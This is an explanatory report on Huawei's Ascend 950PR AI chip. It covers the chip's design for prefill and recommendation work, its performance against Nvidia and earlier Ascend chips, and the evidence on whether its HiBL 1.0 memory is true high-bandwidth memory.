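# Huawei's Ascend 950PR chip and its HiBL 1.0 memory

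## What is the Ascend 950PR, and why did Huawei make a chip for prefill?

The Ascend 950PR is an AI accelerator, a processor for running neural networks, made by the Chinese technology company Huawei. Huawei announced it in September 2025 and launched it in March 2026 on a card called the Atlas 350. "PR" stands for prefill and recommendation, the two jobs Huawei designed the chip for. Prefill is the first stage of answering a prompt, in which a language model processes the input. Recommendation means choosing which products, videos or posts to show a user. The chip succeeds the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025. A companion chip, the Ascend 950DT, is designed for decode (the stage after prefill) and training. The 950PR is also the first Ascend chip with HiBL 1.0, which Huawei describes as its own low-cost high-bandwidth memory, though some outside analysts doubt that description.

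Most data center chips have to handle every stage of a model's work, so their designers give them as much computing power and memory bandwidth as they can. A chip for one stage makes sense only if the stages need different amounts of each.

### Prefill and decode

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage, called prefill, the model passes all the prompt's tokens through its layers in parallel. In each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the earlier token's key to calculate how relevant that token is, and its value to draw information from it. The model stores these keys and values in memory as the KV cache. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer.

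Decode produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip reads the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and the whole KV cache, does a little arithmetic, and adds one more key and value per layer to the cache. Without the cache, the chip would have to recompute the keys and values for the entire text at every step.

Prefill and decode use much the same mathematics, but prefill does far more arithmetic for each byte the chip fetches. In prefill, the chip can load a block of weights once and apply it to thousands of tokens, whereas in decode the same load serves a single token per user. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) calculates the effect for Nvidia's H100, which has a peak rate of 1,979 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format and 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Dividing the first figure by the second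 shows that the chip needs about 590 operations per byte to stay busy. Attention in decode, the step that reads the KV cache, performs about one operation per byte, so it uses less than 0.2% of the available arithmetic. Prefill on the same chip becomes compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic sets its speed, once the prompt is longer than roughly 256 tokens.

The 0.2% figure is a little low. *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a design study of separate prefill and decode chips, puts the H100's speed on ordinary dense matrices at nearly 1,000 trillion operations per second, which would raise the share to about 0.3%. Operators also raise it by batching many users together, so that one read of the weights serves all of them, although the chip must still read each user's KV cache separately. Even with both adjustments, memory still limits decode.

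Prefill slows down with less memory bandwidth, but far less than in proportion. Zhang and colleagues simulated an H100 running BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on prompts of 1,024 tokens. Cutting memory bandwidth by 40% made prefill only 17% slower, while halving the compute made decode only 22% slower. Doubling a prompt's length quadruples the arithmetic in attention (*When Does Disaggregation Pay?*, 2026), so longer prompts should make prefill even less sensitive to bandwidth.

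Since the two stages work best on different hardware, an operator can run them on different chips. *HyCoInfer* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, called prefill-decode disaggregation. One machine processes the prompt and sends the finished KV cache over a network to a second machine, which writes the answer. The split also prevents a problem with sharing a chip, where a long prompt delays answers already in progress.

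Running prefill and decode on separate machines means moving the cache between them, which takes time. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) modelled a small language model, Llama2-7B, with prefill on Nvidia's A100 and decode on a system from the chip company Groq. The pair beat the A100 alone on most practical workloads, even over an ordinary 25-gigabit Ethernet link, but only if the answer was long enough relative to the prompt to make up for the time spent moving the cache. That condition is awkward for a prefill chip because the very long prompts that suit it best also produce the largest caches, so the network between the two machines matters a good deal.

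Disaggregation was already in commercial use before the 950PR. Zhang and colleagues list Nvidia's Dynamo software and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek among its adopters. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes Huawei's own version, which separates prefill from decode on a system of Ascend 910 chips. The 950 series goes further by using a different chip for each stage.

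### Recommendation systems

The chip's second job, recommendation, looks quite different. A recommendation system estimates how likely a user is to click on, watch or buy each candidate item, then ranks the items by that estimate. It represents users, items and past behaviour as embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned from earlier activity and stored in tables. For each request, the system looks up the relevant rows and feeds them through a neural network to score every candidate before the page loads. The network does a lot of arithmetic, while the lookups are small reads scattered across memory. The tables can run to petabytes (millions of gigabytes), far more than any chip holds.

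### High-bandwidth memory and the 2024 export rule

Decode relies on HBM, a stack of DRAM dies joined by vertical connections through the silicon. DRAM is the same basic type of memory that computers and phones use. The stack sits beside the processor on a shared base called an interposer, which has room for thousands of fine wires between the two. Ordinary memory connects to the processor across a circuit board, with far fewer connections.

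HBM is expensive, and very few companies make it. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, estimate that HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip, and that SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States control 97% of production. China's leading DRAM maker, CXMT, was then making second-generation HBM, comparable to what the Korean companies first produced in 2016.

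On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the sale of HBM to China. The rule (Federal Register, 2024) is based on bandwidth density, which is the bandwidth of a memory stack or package divided by its area. Anything above 2 GB/s per square millimetre needs a license, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard, and every HBM stack then in production exceeded that limit. The bureau refuses licenses by default when the buyer is headquartered in China. The stated aim was to "slow PRC attempts to indigenize advanced AI chip production". According to *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the controls also cover certain foreign-made HBM, so they can apply to memory made in Korea.

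The rule covers HBM sold as a separate item and leaves finished processors that contain HBM to other controls, as the law firm WilmerHale explained in *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions on Semiconductors and Advanced Computing* (2024). It took effect only on 31 December, which left time to stockpile. According to Grunewald and Akula, who argue for tighter controls, Chinese companies reportedly bought 7 million Samsung stacks in the last month before the rule took effect, on top of 6 million that Huawei and the internet company Baidu had already put aside. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million stacks would supply about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Huawei had no legal way to refill this reserve from abroad as it planned its next chips.

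### The case Huawei made in September 2025

Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, presented the 950 series in a keynote in Shanghai on 18 September 2025. Xu's *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025) describes the 950PR and the 950DT as the same compute die packaged with different memories. The 950PR uses HiBL 1.0, with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, while the 950DT uses HiZQ 2.0, with 4 TB/s.

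Xu argued for the 950PR by pointing to demand from two workloads. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, were making contexts longer, and longer contexts take more computation before the model can produce the first token of an answer. Shopping, content and social media companies also wanted more accurate and faster recommendations. Xu said both workloads need a lot of parallel arithmetic and comparatively little memory bandwidth. They also don't need huge amounts of memory on the chip, because a "layered" system can keep much of the data elsewhere and fetch it when required. Customers could therefore buy a chip with memory cheaper than the leading kinds of HBM and spend much less on hardware, though Xu didn't say how much less.

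Independent research supports using cheaper memory for prefill. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a prefill chip with cheaper graphics memory ran prefill 8% faster than an H100 at 52% lower hardware cost. But that result came partly from larger arithmetic units, whereas Huawei changed only the memory. Huawei also cut bandwidth more, giving the 950PR 60% less than its decode chip, while the simulations tested a 40% cut. Using the same die for both chips saves Huawei from designing a second processor, but it gives the decode chip more arithmetic capacity than decode can usually use.

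The case for using the 950PR for recommendation is weaker. Xu's claim that recommendation needs less bandwidth is plausible for the neural network, but less obviously so for the table lookups. The 950 die should help with lookups because it can fetch 128 bytes of memory at a time, where earlier chips fetched 512, so small scattered reads waste less. But for recommendation with petabyte-scale tables, Xu proposed in the keynote a hybrid of Huawei's general-purpose servers and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a very large cluster that works as one computer and uses the 950DT.

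Xu did not mention HBM scarcity as a reason, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, thinks it was the main one. According to Epoch AI's 2026 analysis of Huawei's chips, CXMT could not yet make enough HBM for hundreds of thousands of Ascends but was producing meaningful amounts of LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory common in phones. Epoch AI infers that Huawei put something close to LPDDR in the 950PR, assigned that chip to prefill, where slow memory affects performance least, and saved its HBM for the 950DT.

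This account explains two things that Xu's leaves open. The first is why the 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of its predecessor, the 910C, which would be odd if Huawei had all the HBM it wanted. The second is why the 950PR came first, with the 950DT following in late 2026 as CXMT's HBM production grew. The account depends on HiBL 1.0 not being ordinary HBM, which Epoch AI considers likely but has not confirmed. The two explanations are compatible, because a cheap prefill chip can be a sensible product for any company and is close to a necessity for one short of HBM.

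### From announcement to production

Xu promised the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, both as computing cards and as SuperPoD servers, which link into larger clusters. *Huawei Connect 2025*, by the research firm Forrester, gave a slightly different schedule for the products on show, with two SuperPoD servers expected in the first quarter and the Atlas 350 card in the second.

Huawei unveiled the Atlas 350 card with the 950PR at its China Partner Conference on 20 March 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* said Huawei had kept its first-quarter promise but had not given a precise availability date.

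That credit seems generous given a Reuters story published a week later, which BNN Bloomberg ran as *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba*. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Huawei had sent samples to customers in January, that mass production should begin in April, and that full-scale shipments would start in the second half of the year. On that schedule, Huawei sent samples and held a launch event in the first quarter, but customers who wanted the chip in quantity would have to wait months.

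Epoch AI dates mass production earlier, to the first quarter, and in one place to the beginning of 2026, but does not say how it knows. The two accounts may refer to different steps, since a factory has to make the dies well before anyone can assemble finished cards in volume, or one of them may be wrong. The difference has little effect on Epoch AI's argument about memory, because CXMT's HBM output was small in either month.

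At the Huawei Connect conference in September 2026, Wang Tao, then Huawei's rotating chairman, said that Ascend 950 "supernodes" (another name for SuperPoDs) were in commercial use at scale, according to Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). He did not distinguish between the 950PR and the 950DT, so his statement does not show when either chip began to ship in volume.

Wang also gave dates for the next generation, which is again split into two chips but reverses their release order. The 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. If Huawei put the prefill chip first in 2026 because HBM was scarce, the new order may mean that it expects the shortage to ease.

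## How fast is the 950PR, and which work does it suit?

Chip makers quote computing speed in PFLOPS, or quadrillions (10^15) of arithmetic operations per second. The figure depends on the number format. FP8 stores each number in 8 bits, and FP4 uses 4. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster and models smaller but reduces precision. The 950 series uses a 4-bit format called MXFP4, in which each block of numbers shares a scaling factor, which lets 4 bits cover a wider range of values.

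Xu announced the 950 die at 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in MXFP4, with 2 TB/s for communication with other chips. Epoch AI lists the 950PR with 128 GB of memory and 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth. At the launch, Tom's Hardware reported less of both for the Atlas 350 card, at 112 GB and 1.4 TB/s. It also reported 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4 and a power rating of 600 watts for the card.

| | 950PR as announced | Atlas 350 card | 950DT as announced | 910C |
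|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 compute | 2 PFLOPS | 1.56 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | no native support |
| FP8 compute | 1 PFLOPS | 0.80 PFLOPS | 1 PFLOPS | no native support |
| 16-bit compute | not announced | 0.43 PFLOPS | not announced | about 0.78 PFLOPS |
| Memory | 128 GB | 112 GB | 144 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 1.4 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s |
| Links to other chips | 2 TB/s | up to 0.42 TB/s | 2 TB/s | 0.8 TB/s |

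All the compute figures are theoretical peaks. The 910C's memory figures match those *SMC-AI* (2026), a study of large atomic simulations, gives for a two-die Ascend 910 package. The 910C's compute figure is the 300 PFLOPS Xu gave for a 384-chip system, divided by 384. Xu didn't name the number format, but it is almost certainly 16-bit, because the 910C has no native FP8.

### Why the card falls short of the chip

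Huawei's architecture white paper for the 950 series lists two versions of the 950PR, one with 32 working cores and one with 28. The 32-core version reaches 0.92 PFLOPS in FP8 and 1.78 PFLOPS in MXFP4. The Atlas 350 uses the 28-core version, which has seven-eighths of the compute, memory and bandwidth. Neither version reaches the rates Xu announced in the keynote, which describe the best version of the die. That version has 36 cores, slightly exceeds the announced rates, and is available only in the 950DT.

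Chip makers commonly switch off faulty cores and sell the rest of the die, and Huawei is probably doing that here. It does the same with its decode chip, the 950DT. Huawei rates its Atlas 650E server, which holds eight 950DTs, at 12.48 PFLOPS in MXFP4 with 768 GB of memory, or 1.56 PFLOPS and 96 GB per chip. The larger Atlas 950 SuperPoD seems to use better dies, since Huawei rates 1,024 of its chips at up to 1,000 PFLOPS in FP8, close to 1 PFLOPS each.

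The Atlas 350 card also loses most of the bare chip's 2 TB/s communication speed. Huawei specifies 0.42 TB/s when two cards are linked and 0.32 TB/s per card in a group of four. Tom's Hardware listed the chip's figure for the card. A customer who wants to spread a large model over many 950PRs would do better with a SuperPoD server than with cards.

Xu said the new generations, starting with the 950 series, would have "double the memory access bandwidth of their predecessors". As announced, the 950PR has half the bandwidth of the 910C, and the 950DT has only 25% more than the 910C. Xu also promised larger memory, but the announced 950PR has the same 128 GB as the 910C, and the card has less.

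In 16-bit arithmetic, the 950PR card reaches 0.43 PFLOPS, a little over half the rate of the older 910C. It may also be slower in 8-bit work. The 910C can't run FP8 directly, but it can use 8-bit integers (INT8). SGLang's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, a guide to running that model on Ascend chips, recommends INT8 settings for the 910C's generation. If the 910C runs INT8 at twice its 16-bit rate, as most AI chips do, it is almost twice as fast as the 950PR card in 8 bits too. The 950PR's clear advantage in raw speed is therefore in FP4, and customers who keep their models in 8 or 16 bits may not benefit from it.

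### How many tokens keep the chip busy

At the announced FP8 rates, peak compute divided by memory bandwidth comes to 625 operations per byte for the 950PR and 250 for the 950DT. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same ratio as 156 for Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip, in a 16-bit format.

We can convert this to tokens by assuming that each weight takes one byte, as in FP8. For every token, the chip multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per weight. The 950PR must therefore process about 313 tokens at once to reach its full computing speed, and the 950DT must process 125. These counts are the same in FP4, because the chip computes twice as fast and each byte holds two weights. The card's own figures give about 290 tokens.

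Almost any serious prompt has more than 313 tokens, so the two chips should be about equally fast in prefill. For a model with 100 GB of one-byte weights, processing a 10,000-token prompt takes 2 × 10^15 operations, or two seconds at 1 PFLOPS. Reading the weights once takes 0.06 seconds on the 950PR and 0.025 on the 950DT, both small compared with two seconds.

When decoding for a single user, however, the chip has to read all 100 GB for every token. This limits the 950PR, at 1.6 TB/s, to at most 16 tokens per second, and the 950DT, at 4 TB/s, to 40. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take at least 63 seconds on the 950PR and 25 on the 950DT. The 910C, which the 950PR replaces, has a bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s and could manage 32 tokens per second, twice as many as the 950PR.

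This simple model leaves out several things, including the KV cache, and most of them make the 950PR look worse. Once the weights are loaded, the 950PR has 28 GB left and the 950DT has 44 GB. If each user's cache takes 1 GB, the 950PR can serve 28 users at a time and the 950DT 44. Each step then reads the full memory, so the 950PR produces about 350 tokens per second in total and the 950DT about 1,220. The 950DT's lead grows from 2.5 times to 3.5 times because it has more free memory as well as more bandwidth.

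The estimates also leave out the arithmetic in attention, which adds to prefill time on both chips, and communication between chips, which slows any model that spans several of them. But some software predicts several tokens per pass through the weights, which can raise decode speed above these ceilings on either chip.

The 950PR needs more tokens to stay busy during prefill when it runs a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token. If each token uses one-twentieth of the expert weights, an average weight serves only one token in twenty, so the chip needs about 6,250 tokens instead of 313. Long agent contexts easily exceed that, but short chat prompts reach it only if the operator processes many of them together.

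The 950PR is therefore a reasonable chip for processing long documents, codebases and agent histories, and for tasks such as classification where the answer is only a few tokens. It is a poor choice for chat or long reasoning unless another chip does the decoding.

### What Huawei changed on the die

According to Epoch AI, the 950 has two compute dies of about 400 mm² each, while the 910C had two of about 665 mm². The Chinese foundry SMIC makes the 950's dies on its N+3 process, which fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the process Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. The 40% cut in silicon area partly explains why 16-bit compute fell.

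Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies to improve yield, the share of dies that work. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, whereas the 950 relies much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² phone chip. At the same defect density, the yield would be about 35% for a 400 mm² Ascend die and 18% for a 665 mm² one. A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so it would produce over three times as many working ones. Huawei has not published its real yields, but this difference shows why it might accept a slower chip.

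Huawei used some of the remaining area to make the chip more flexible. Earlier Ascends relied on SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which one instruction applies the same operation to a block of numbers. This is efficient only when the numbers are adjacent in memory. The 950 adds SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), in which many threads run the same program but each can calculate its own memory address. Nvidia's CUDA software uses the same model.

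The system described in *CANNBot-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei paper on generating code for these chips, uses SIMT when the data determines which addresses to read, and SIMD for regular patterns. Each vector core, the part of the chip that handles operations other than large matrix multiplications, can run up to 2,048 threads in groups of 32. The 950 also improves SIMD, because it can now keep intermediate results in registers, right beside the arithmetic units, through a whole series of operations. Older chips read each vector operation's inputs from an on-chip buffer and wrote the result back.

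Another addition is HiF8, Huawei's own 8-bit format. Xu said its precision is close to that of FP16, the standard 16-bit format, at about the efficiency of FP8. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values and a 16-bit number 65,536, so the claim makes sense only if it means that models lose little accuracy in HiF8. How much they lose depends on the model, and Xu gave no test results.

For recommendation models, the 950PR's most useful change is probably the move to 128-byte memory reads. An embedding row of 64 numbers in a 16-bit format takes exactly 128 bytes. An older chip such as the 910C fetches 512 bytes to get it and wastes three-quarters of the transfer. For scattered rows of this size, the 910C's 3.2 TB/s of bandwidth delivers only 0.8 TB/s of useful data, while the 950PR can in principle use its full 1.6 TB/s. The 950PR could then look up twice as many rows per second with half the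 bandwidth.

The 950PR loses its advantage as rows get larger. The two chips are equally fast at 256 bytes, and the 910C is twice as fast at 512 bytes. The advantage also applies only to rows in the 950PR's own memory, but recommendation systems look up some rows far more often than others, so keeping the popular ones there would make good use of this design.

### Comparison with Nvidia's chips

Zhang Dixuan, who heads Huawei's Ascend computing business, compared the Atlas 350 at its launch with the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China under US export rules. TrendForce reported that the card's 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4 was roughly 2.8 times the H20's performance, and Tom's Hardware gave the ratio as 2.87.

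The H20 has no native FP4 support, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), a guide to running a large model on H20s, confirms this. Taken literally, the claim implies that the H20 delivers 0.54 PFLOPS in FP4, which also doesn't match its published rates of 0.296 PFLOPS in FP8 and 0.148 PFLOPS in 16-bit formats. The card's FP4 rate is 5.3 times the H20's FP8 rate.

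The 2.87 figure most likely compares the two chips' 16-bit rates, not FP4. The card's 16-bit rate is 0.425 PFLOPS before rounding, and dividing that by the other chip's 0.148 gives 2.87. The ratio in FP8 is similar, at 2.7. If so, Huawei's number is a fair comparison of peak compute in a format that both chips support, and it became misleading when news reports attached it to the FP4 figure.

The H20 has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, about 2.9 times as much as the Atlas 350. The Atlas 350 leads in arithmetic by almost exactly the same factor, so it should be clearly faster at prefill and clearly slower at decode. It also draws 50% more power, which reduces its lead in 16-bit arithmetic per watt to about 1.9 times.

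Huawei's other comparisons with the H20 show how much such multiples depend on the task. TrendForce cites a Chinese report that the new chip generates multimodal content, such as images, up to 60% faster than the H20, well short of 2.87 times. AAP's *Huawei Cloud*, a company announcement from September 2025, says Huawei's older CloudMatrix384 system delivered three to four times the H20's inference performance per card. If both claims hold, the older chip's lead over the H20 in that inference comparison was larger than the new chip's lead in multimodal generation.

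The 950PR, as announced, has about half the FP8 compute (1 PFLOPS against 1.98) and about half the memory bandwidth (1.6 TB/s against 3.35) of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Its ratio of compute to bandwidth is therefore close to the H100's, at 625 operations per byte against 590. Nvidia's newer B300 has a higher ratio than the 950PR. Epoch AI lists the B300 at 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4 and 8 TB/s, or about 1,690 operations per byte, compared with 1,250 for the 950PR in the same format.

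By this measure, the 950PR is no more specialised for prefill than chips that Nvidia sells for every stage. It looks specialised mainly when compared with the 950DT. The B300 is much more powerful, with 6.75 times the FP4 compute and five times the bandwidth of the announced 950PR, or 8.7 and 5.7 times those of the Atlas 350 card. Epoch AI suggests that a closer match is the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, an Nvidia card with graphics memory that has the same 2 PFLOPS of FP4 compute and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth as the announced chip.

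### Measured results

The only published measurements made on the 950PR itself seem to be Huawei's own, and they mainly test software. Buyers of Nvidia's chips can look beyond peak figures to independent tests. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports tests of one model in 175 configurations between June and September 2026.

Pan and colleagues used AI agents to write code for 53 operators and ran it on a 950PR in October 2026. An operator is a single step of a model's computation, such as attention or normalisation. The code was on average 1.33 times as fast as a baseline and scored 78.6 out of 100. Under the scoring rules in *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), code earns 20 points for compiling, up to 30 for correct results and up to 50 for speed. The speed score depends on where the running time falls between that of Huawei's standard PyTorch version and the theoretical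 limit of the hardware.

On the public test cases, every operator compiled and gave correct results, which is worth 50 points. The average score was 79.3, so the code earned about 29 of the 50 points for speed. On hidden cases for the hardest operators, which include the attention steps of large language models, it earned only about 15 of the 50 speed points. This suggests that much of the chip's capacity goes unused in the kind of operation that prefill depends on. Better code could recover some of that capacity, so the scores reflect the current software more than the chip's limits.

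The results are also of little use for checking the headline specifications. Pan and colleagues give no rate in PFLOPS or tokens per second. When Gao and colleagues described the benchmark in July 2026, it covered 16-bit and 32-bit numbers and INT8, while FP8, HiF8 and FP4 were still planned. Other developers were slow to move to the new chip. *AscendGYM* (2026), another benchmark for Ascend code, still used the 910C in November.

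BestHub's *How DeepSeek V4 and Huawei Ascend 950 Redefined China’s AI Chip Landscape* repeats a claim that DeepSeek V4 runs at 4,700 tokens per second per card, with 10 to 20 milliseconds between output tokens. Both numbers describe decode, the job Huawei gave to the 950DT. Readers would need to know which 950 chip produced them, how long the prompts were and how many cards shared the model before using them to judge the 950PR.

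## What is HiBL 1.0, and is it high-bandwidth memory?

Huawei describes HiBL 1.0, the memory in the 950PR, as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Unnamed sources told Reuters that it is DDR, the ordinary memory used in servers and PCs, and Epoch AI thinks it is close to LPDDR. If HBM means stacks of DRAM dies beside the processor on an interposer, most of the evidence is against Huawei's description. But all of it is indirect, because nobody seems to have published an examination of the memory itself.

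### What Huawei has said

In the September 2025 keynote, Xu introduced HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT's HiZQ 2.0 as "two proprietary HBMs". He described HiBL as low-cost and "more cost-effective than HBM3E and HBM4E", but gave no price. The comparison with HBM4E can't be based on market prices, because memory makers were still preparing to mass-produce the previous generation, HBM4, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. Almost any slower DRAM would probably be cheaper than HBM3E, so Xu's claim may well be true but doesn't help identify HiBL.

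Huawei has not named the manufacturer either. In September 2026, with the 950PR already on sale, it still had not explained where or how the two memories are made, according to Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). "Proprietary" may mean only that Huawei designed the memory or set its specifications. CXMT is the obvious candidate, but a Huawei plant is also possible, because Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Huawei wants to own memory and packaging as well as processor manufacturing.

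News reports often repeat Huawei's label, which does not independently confirm that the memory is HBM. Tom's Hardware, for example, described the memory on the Atlas 350 card as proprietary HBM.

### The report of DDR memory

In a Reuters story that BNN Bloomberg ran in March 2026, sources contradicted Huawei, saying the 950PR uses "traditional DDR memory" while a premium version has faster HBM. Huawei did not reply to Reuters' request for comment.

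The sources also knew about Huawei's prices and shipping plans, so they may well have known what memory customers were getting. It is less clear which chip they meant by the premium version. The two 950PR versions in Huawei's white paper use the same type of memory. The 950DT is an unlikely match because by September Huawei was quoting more than three times the price the sources gave for the premium version. Either Huawei was planning a product it had not announced, or the sources were wrong about some of the details.

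"DDR" may also be a loose description. LPDDR is the low-power branch of the DDR (double data rate) family, and someone who wanted to say that the chip doesn't use HBM might call LPDDR "DDR". In that case, Reuters' sources and Epoch AI could be describing the same memory.

### Epoch AI's evidence

Epoch AI's most direct evidence is a purported picture of the 950PR. It shows two compute dies in the middle, with what look like communication dies on either side. The large modules above and below appear to be memory, and they are too far from the compute dies to be HBM, which connects through fine interposer wires that have to be short. LPDDR needs far fewer wires and can sit further away. If the picture is genuine, it is strong evidence against ordinary HBM, but Epoch AI doesn't vouch for its authenticity, and a mock-up or early prototype could differ from the chip Huawei sells.

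Epoch AI also argues that CXMT could not have supplied enough HBM. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) supports this, reporting in January that technical barriers and requirements to use Chinese equipment had delayed CXMT's mass production of HBM, and that a smaller Chinese maker, JHICC, was producing older HBM only on a limited scale.

Even with foreign memory, it is hard to see how Huawei could have planned the 950PR around HBM. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT's HBM output in 2026 to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, which have the same 128 GB as the 950PR. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's remaining foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 could supply another 430,000. The total of 680,000 to 730,000 chips is slightly below the 750,000 950PRs that Reuters' sources said Huawei planned for 2026. Using all this memory for the 950PR would also leave none for the 910C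 or the 950DT. These estimates are rough, especially for smuggling.

Huawei had an alternative in CXMT's LPDDR. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, CXMT had started mass-producing LPDDR5 and DDR5 while it was still sending out samples of HBM3, a newer generation than the HBM in the 910C. Huawei already used CXMT's mobile memory. K Research (2026), a Chinese research publisher, reports that a teardown found a CXMT package alongside the Kirin 9030 Pro Max, a Huawei phone chip. Neither report shows that Huawei used LPDDR in the 950PR.

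The order in which the two chips appeared is weaker evidence, though Epoch AI links it to the growth of CXMT's HBM output. The 950DT's HiZQ 2.0 memory is much faster than HiBL and probably harder to make, which could have delayed the chip regardless of what HiBL was made of.

The 950PR's rising price seems to fit Huawei's account better. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the price had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, and blamed HBM costs for price rises across the industry. A chip without HBM should have avoided that pressure. However, ordinary DRAM was almost certainly becoming more expensive as well. K Research puts CXMT's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 at 719% above a year earlier, even though the company was selling hardly any HBM. Strong demand for the 950PR could also have raised its price.

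Epoch AI says the 950PR "likely" uses memory other than HBM when discussing the design, but states without qualification that the memory is LPDDR when estimating production. Its figure for total Ascend output depends on that assumption, so the figure's agreement with other estimates provides only limited support for the LPDDR theory.

### Bandwidth per gigabyte

HiBL's published specifications offer another check. Dividing bandwidth by capacity shows how quickly a chip can read its own memory.

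| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Bandwidth per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 12.5 GB/s |
| HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 27.8 GB/s |
| 950DT, smaller version | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 41.7 GB/s |
| HBM in the 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 25 GB/s |
| LPDDR5X in a Huawei phone | 12 GB | about 0.08 TB/s | 6.4 GB/s |

Per gigabyte, HiBL has half the bandwidth of the 910C's HBM and about twice that of the phone's memory. The phone figure is based on the LPDDR5X-9600 memory that K Research lists for the Kirin 9030 Pro, and assumes the 64-bit connection usual in phones.

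The ratio of bandwidth to capacity isn't enough to identify HiBL, because it depends on how designers arrange the memory as well as on its type. The two versions of the 950DT, for example, have the same bandwidth, but the one with less memory has 50% more bandwidth per gigabyte. In principle, Huawei could also lower the ratio by running HBM slowly or building taller stacks that share one connection. But it would have little reason to run scarce HBM at half speed. The HBM stacks in the 910C hold 16 GB and deliver 0.4 TB/s each, so eight of them would match the 950PR's 128 GB but have twice its bandwidth, while four would match its 1.6 TB/s but hold only 64 GB.

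LPDDR could reach 1.6 TB/s, or 12.8 trillion bits per second, if the connection were wide enough. Each LPDDR5X-9600 data line carries 9.6 billion bits per second, so the chip would need about 1,333 lines. At a slower standard speed of 8.533 billion bits per second, it would need 1,500. That is about 20 times as many lines as a phone uses, but far fewer than the 8,192 used by eight ordinary HBM stacks.

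Memory vendors already sell LPDDR in packages wide enough to make this practical. A product sheet from Lexar Enterprise (2026) describes an LPDDR5X package for AI inference with 256 data lines. Six of these packages at 8,533 megatransfers per second would deliver slightly over 1.6 TB/s. Lexar advertises about 40% of the bandwidth of data center AI memory at a fifth to a tenth of the cost. These are the seller's own figures, but they suggest why such a design would appeal to Huawei.

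The Atlas 350 card has exactly seven-eighths of the full chip's memory and bandwidth, which would make sense if the 950PR has eight 16 GB memory packages and the card uses seven. If each package had 256 data lines, the memory would need to run at only 6,250 megatransfers per second, just below the 6,400 of standard LPDDR5. CXMT already makes LPDDR5, which is an older type than LPDDR5X. The numbers fit this layout well, but they would fit others too, so they show only that Huawei could have built HiBL from LPDDR.

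### Could HiBL be a custom kind of HBM?

Epoch AI also raises the possibility that CXMT designed a custom memory for Huawei, perhaps a hybrid of HBM and ordinary DRAM. Companies usually follow industry standards so that they can buy from several suppliers, but Huawei had less reason to do so if it expected to buy only from CXMT. The memory could then have some features of HBM, such as stacked dies, and whether it counts as HBM would depend partly on how the term is defined.

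The US export rule's limit of 2 GB/s per square millimetre gives one definition of high-bandwidth memory that doesn't depend on industry standards. At 1.6 TB/s, HiBL would exceed that limit if its packages covered less than 800 square millimetres in total, or less than 100 each if there are eight. Huawei has not published the size of the packages.

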